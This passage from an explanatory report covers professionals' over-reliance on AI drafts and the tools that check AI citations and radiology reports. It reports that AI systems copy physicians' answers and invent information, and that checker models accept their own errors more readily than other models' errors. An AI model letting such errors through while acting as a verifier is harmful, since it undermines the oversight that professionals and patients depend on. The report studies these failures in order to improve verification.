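The trial can't show which order is better for catching the rare serious mistake, though its result seems to count against deciding first. The AI scored 87% by itself, and the researchers had planted no errors. When advice is usually better than the reader's own judgment, being pulled towards it raises the average score. Even with an AI this good, physicians who had decided first lowered their score on those decisions in 8% of cases after seeing its analysis, and raised it in 36%.

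The software was also prone to anchoring. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. Koyuturk and colleagues observed the same copying, which makes the AI's agreement much weaker evidence for the physician's diagnoses than it seems. A hospital that wants doctors to commit first should have them record their answers where the AI can't read them. It should also expect some doctors to skip this step. Six of the 43 physicians assigned to go first did not always follow the procedure, and some of them pasted in the case without their own answers.

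### Prompts that force a pause

In 2021, before chatbots were writing reports, Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions", which are ways to make people stop and think, such as having them wait for a system's advice or ask for it. These methods reduced over-reliance on the system more than explanations of its advice did, but users gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best.

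In those experiments, people chose between set answers. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, studied a task closer to editing an AI draft. They gave 34 people company HR documents and asked them to correct AI-written answers to employees' questions, some of which contained invented information. The software sometimes made people highlight text, write their own answer first or read before they could continue.

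These prompts improved the overall quality of the finished answers but did not significantly reduce the damage from invented information. Some people wrote a correct answer themselves, then added the AI's text to the end, even when the two conflicted.

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried a display that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. It seemed to make people more aware of what they had reused, but only four people tested it. Writers also can't tell whether a paragraph's references are sound just from knowing that it came from the AI.

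### Showing the source passage beside the claim

Displaying the quoted passage next to the claim makes citations quicker and cheaper to check. In the earlier example, a ten-minute check cost the lawyer $25 and was worth making only if at least 1.4% of citations were wrong. If reading a displayed passage takes one minute, costs $2.50 and exposes 60% of wrong citations instead of 90%, the check is worth making at an error rate of about 0.2%. Reading the passages for 40 citations would take 40 minutes, compared with more than six and a half hours to open all 40 sources.

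Some evidence suggests that access to sources helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Welzel and Vincent summarise another result of the experiment that counted how often American adults opened an AI system's links. Explanations made people trust right and wrong answers alike, while clickable sources encouraged them to accept right answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. However, most of the participants never opened a source.

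Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found a similar split when they gave chatbot users tools for checking facts. Some people always checked and others never did, depending on their personal characteristics. A chatbot with a warm manner made people agree with more wrong answers. Making a link easier to use doesn't help readers who never click, but they might notice a passage already on the page.

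Showing the source passages alongside a report won't guarantee that readers compare them carefully. People in the human resources experiment had the source document and still let invented information through. The court software that showed law students highlighted quotations from each file is a more encouraging example, although the students finished with only slightly fewer errors than the software made alone. Neither experiment compared the same cited report with and without the passages, and a law firm or hospital would need that comparison before paying for the feature.

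The display would also help with some faults more than others. An invented source would have no passage to show, and readers would usually notice if a passage was irrelevant. They would see that a qualification had been dropped only if the extract was long enough to include it. The display would not reveal that a quoted judgment had been overruled.

### Responsibility and incentives

Professional rules assume that people check more carefully when they are responsible for the result. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested that assumption on 96 licensed physicians in China, in four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, read GPT-5.2's advice and could then change the diagnosis.

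| What the physicians learned about responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| A reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible had no measurable effect. They may have assumed so already, and because the patients were fictional, they faced no risk of being sued. The reminder at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Accuracy was lower with shared responsibility, but the difference was not statistically significant.

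Physicians who received the reminder agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than physicians in the first two groups, so the reminder did not work by making them resist the AI. Physicians with shared responsibility also agreed and revised more often than the first two groups, but their accuracy did not improve and may have fallen. The reminder may therefore have helped physicians judge when to follow the AI, but confirming this would require separate accuracy results for right and wrong advice.

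Liu and Wu measured the gap between each physician's confidence and correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. The average with the reminder was just 0.04, which is hard to believe if they calculated it case by case. Physicians who were wrong on more than a quarter of cases must then have been almost certain which diagnoses were wrong, and submitted them anyway. Liu and Wu may instead have compared each physician's average confidence with their average correctness, which would produce a small gap much more easily.

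Money can also change behaviour, as the puzzle experiment with payment and feedback showed, but participants there still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. Incentives and reminders work best when readers can tell that a particular answer is in doubt. A physician can notice when a report disagrees with their own opinion about a diagnosis, but a lawyer who has never read the cited case has no opinion to compare with the report, so a reminder triggered by disagreement would never appear.

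### Alarm fatigue

People learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect for this reason, and Liu and Wu raise the same concern about their reminder. If 2% of a tool's references are wrong, a prompt to check each one will be unnecessary 49 times out of 50.

Readers should keep responding to a selective prompt for longer, because far more of its alerts are correct. Suppose it flags 90% of the wrong references and 5% of the right ones. Among 1,000 references, it would flag 18 of the 20 wrong ones and 49 of the 980 right ones, so about one alert in four would be correct. It would miss the other two wrong references.

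No one knows how long the benefit would last in practice. The physicians in the traffic-light trial worked for about 75 minutes, and a typical participant in the disclaimer experiment finished in under ten minutes. A doctor who used the tool every day would see more coloured lights in a week than those physicians saw in the whole trial.

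## Checking reports and citations by machine

Software can check every citation in a report before a professional reads it and flag the sources worth opening. A full check has three parts, each harder than the last: confirming that the source exists, that the reference describes it correctly, and that the source supports the sentence citing it.

### What each check involves

To confirm that a source exists, software splits the reference into title, authors, year and identifier, then looks for a match in large catalogues of publications. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free tool that searches three of them and scores how closely the best match resembles the reference. The software can work without the text of the source, but it needs the catalogues. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), even the best language models scored below 7 out of 100 when they had to recover case citations without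 a database.

Checking a reference's details means comparing them with the catalogue's record. *CiteCheck* (2026) gives a language model both and asks it to score how well they match from 0 to 10. A middling score suggests a real paper with some details wrong, and a low one suggests an unrelated or invented paper. A catalogue record can't confirm a quotation's page number, however, because that requires the text itself.

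Checking whether a source supports a claim always requires at least part of the source's text. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a function, is a finite sum. The claim cites a calculus textbook that defines the series as an infinite sum. The link can work and the textbook can cover the right subject even though the claim is wrong.

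Publishers charge for many papers, so a checker may have only the abstract. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) reports that a language model working from abstracts recognised 81% of supported claims and 90% of contradicted ones. It recognised only 56% of the claims that the abstract could not settle, and often gave a firm verdict on the rest. Giving the model the whole paper improved the results only when the software first picked out the relevant passages.

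### False alarms from reference checkers

Even the easier checks produce many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found 33 faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
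| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tools often misread references in PDF files, and the catalogues they searched were incomplete. HalRef is designed for papers in one academic association's format, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from a single document, so some tools may do better on other documents. But a reader who treated "not found" as proof of fabrication would have wrongly accused many authors.

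### LePhantomCite and the closed law reports

The most detailed test of all three checks comes from law. To build the LePhantomCite benchmark, Liu and colleagues at Princeton took 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in US federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They planted errors in half of the excerpts and added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided, only 42 of which were correct. About a quarter of the benchmark's 4,499 citations are wrong.

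The researchers tested five models on 390 of the excerpts, both without tools and as agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American judgments. Searching raised the share of errors that GPT-5 caught from 58% to 84%, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained errors. Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, caught 63% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged contained errors.

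| Planted error | Caught by GPT-5 agent | Caught by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| Name and number belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 4% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated ruling | 83% | 66% |

The invented cases were easier to catch than many of those that chatbots invent, because the researchers placed them in series of law reports that don't exist. A chatbot can place an invented case in a genuine series. The altered quotations were probably harder to catch than usual, since they differed from the original by only a word or two.

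Wrong page numbers were hard to catch largely because the official page numbers for many cases are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis, which charge for access. About a fifth of the judgments the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

Limited access also caused false alarms. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. GPT-5 confirmed one such case, *Walters v. Benedict College*, by finding another court document that cited it. CourtListener does not show whether a case is still good law, and LePhantomCite does not test for overruled cases.

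Canada has a free national database of judgments, CanLII, and one Canadian tribunal said that verifying a case takes only "a simple search" there. But Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that CanLII does not allow AI agents to search it, so a person has to do the search.

Full briefs would be harder to check than these excerpts, which typically had two citations each. GPT-5 still reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, and the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. The agents did find more than ten slips that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as a volume number of 216 instead of 276.

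### Why most flags can be false

In a report with fewer errors than LePhantomCite's excerpts, a larger share of the same checker's flags will be false, because there are more sound citations to flag by mistake. The share of flags that are right is called the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of citations that are wrong, *s* is the checker's sensitivity, or the share of wrong citations it flags, and *f* is the share of right citations it flags.

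The selective prompt in the earlier alarm-fatigue example had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so *f* was 5%. With 2% of 1,000 references wrong, 18 of its 67 flags (27%) were right. The table shows how this share changes with the error rate.

| Citations that are wrong | True flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Flags that are right | Unflagged citations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
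| 1% | 9 | 50 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 16% | 144 | 42 | 77% | 2.0% |

The tools tested so far would do worse than this example. If 2% of references were faulty, only 2% to 4% of the flags from Badalova and Mayr's five tools would be right, assuming the tools caught faults and raised false alarms at the same rates as in the test. A rough conversion of the LePhantomCite results gives about 4% of flags being right for GPT-5 and 17% for Claude Code.

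A flag that is right 27% of the time is still useful. At ten minutes each, opening the 67 flagged sources takes about 11 hours, while opening all 1,000 takes about 167. But the first three flags will all be false about 39% of the time, and a lawyer who has just opened three sound cases may skip the fourth flag. With a tool whose flags are right 4% of the time, a reader has an even chance of seeing at least 17 false alarms before the first real fault.

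### Proofreading radiology reports

Hospitals have tested automatic proofreading on real reports, where errors are less common than in most experiments. The software compares parts of a report with each other. It might detect, for example, that the findings describe a bone fragment in the left little finger while the conclusion puts it in the right. This is easier than checking a citation because it requires no outside source.

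*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on Chinese emergency radiology reports. On 100 reports with 64 planted errors, the model caught 84% after seeing six example reports, and about 92% of its flags were right. Two junior radiologists caught 52% and 53% of the errors, and two senior radiologists caught 84% and 94%.

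The researchers then gave the model 800 real reports that no senior doctor had reviewed yet. It flagged 207, of which 117 contained a true error, a positive predictive value of 56.5%. Seventeen of the 90 false alarms still suggested a useful improvement, such as a clearer conclusion. At least 117 of the 800 reports, or about 15%, therefore contained an error. This high rate includes spelling mistakes and wrong units as well as missing findings.

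*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used reports in which errors were much rarer. The 1,000 reports came from a public hospital database and excluded any that doctors had already marked as erroneous. A model given a single prompt to find errors and rule out false alarms flagged about 190 reports, of which only 12 (6.3%) contained a true error.

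The researchers then split the work into three steps. A small, cheap model extracted the findings and conclusion, a stronger model listed possible errors, and the stronger model then re-examined each one in a separate prompt. This cut the number of flagged reports to 88, of which 14 (15.9%) had a true error. If a radiologist spends one minute on each flag, the cost per error found falls from about $77 to $30, using the researchers' figures for pay and computing. The real saving may be smaller because the remaining false alarms are subtler and may take longer to judge. In a sample of 30, about half were for wording that doctors would consider acceptable.

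Neither study shows how many errors the software missed in the real reports. This kind of proofreading also can't find an error that is consistent throughout the report. For example, if a radiologist overlooks a tumour, neither the findings nor the conclusion will mention it.

### Fixed rules and a second model

A checker can also block a doubtful statement before it enters a patient's record. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an October 2026 simulation that compared fixed rules with checking by a model. Six AI agents prepared radiology documents for 48 invented cases, most of which also had a version containing a plausible but misleading document. The researchers added 11 fixed rules, such as requiring that a cited document exist and be current, and then a language model that judged whether the sources supported each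 statement.

| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% |
| Fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Fixed rules and a checking model | 13.2% |

The two safeguards together removed about a third of the serious errors. The reduction from the rules alone could be due to chance. Even with both in place, 68% of the blocks stopped a correct action. The agents could revise and resubmit blocked work, so these false alarms did not measurably reduce how many tasks they completed. In a hospital, some false alarms would take up a doctor's time.

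The remaining errors are more worrying for anyone who relies on citations. When a misleading document was present, 58% of the agents' seriously wrong statements cited it. In one case, a letter from another hospital put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. A statement copied from that letter would be wrong even though a real source supports it. To catch the error, a checker must notice that the department's own report contradicts the letter and decide which to believe.

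### Checkers that share the writer's errors

A database lookup doesn't depend on what a language model has learned, so it can expose a reference that the model invented. A second model that judges whether a source supports a claim may make the same mistake as the first. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than the others' errors. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those odds, a model that accepted half of the others' errors would accept 70% to 89% of its own.

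When the models answered the question again without seeing their first attempt, they still repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. These were fairly small models working with images, so the rates may not apply to leading models reading text. Still, the result is a reason to doubt a product that drafts a memo and then asks the same model to approve it.

Using a model from another developer as the checker may help, but the evidence is mixed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the mixed pair may have beaten Opus 4.6 alone because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer.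 Song also cites an analysis of more than 350 models which found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

In the radiology simulation, replacing the small checking model with Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not reduce errors further for the two agents tested. Eminovic and colleagues suggest the remaining errors looked well supported to any checker.

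Shared errors can also make checkers look more accurate than they are. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* scored eight model judges against correct answers set by six language models. If all the models misread a source in the same way, the test would count their mistake as correct.

### What a clean result leaves to the reader

A clean result can mislead readers as much as a false alarm if they don't know what the software checked. A tool that only confirms that a source exists would pass every citation to a real source, even when the source doesn't support the claim. The State Farm lawyer wrongly assumed that her tool had checked its own citations.

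Even after a good checker finds that a source supports a claim, a reader may still need to open the source. For the lawyer in the earlier example, opening it is worthwhile if the chance that the citation is wrong exceeds about 1.4%. If 2% of citations are wrong, a clean result from the checker in the table lowers that chance to 0.2%, and the lawyer can reasonably leave the source unopened. If 16% are wrong, the rate from Jeong's first judge, a clean result lowers it only to 2.0%, so the lawyer should still open the source. Readers therefore need to know the drafting tool's error rate as well as the checker's.

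No experiment has measured how lawyers or doctors treat citations that a checker has passed, but the Nottingham mammography results suggest that readers may look less carefully at unflagged items. A firm could test this by planting a few errors among the passed citations and counting how many its staff catch.

The work left for the reader is mostly judgment that depends on knowing the case. A lawyer has to decide whether a flagged paraphrase changes the meaning of a ruling, and a doctor has to decide which of two conflicting records to believe. Someone also has to look for relevant cases that the report left out, which a citation checker can't flag.
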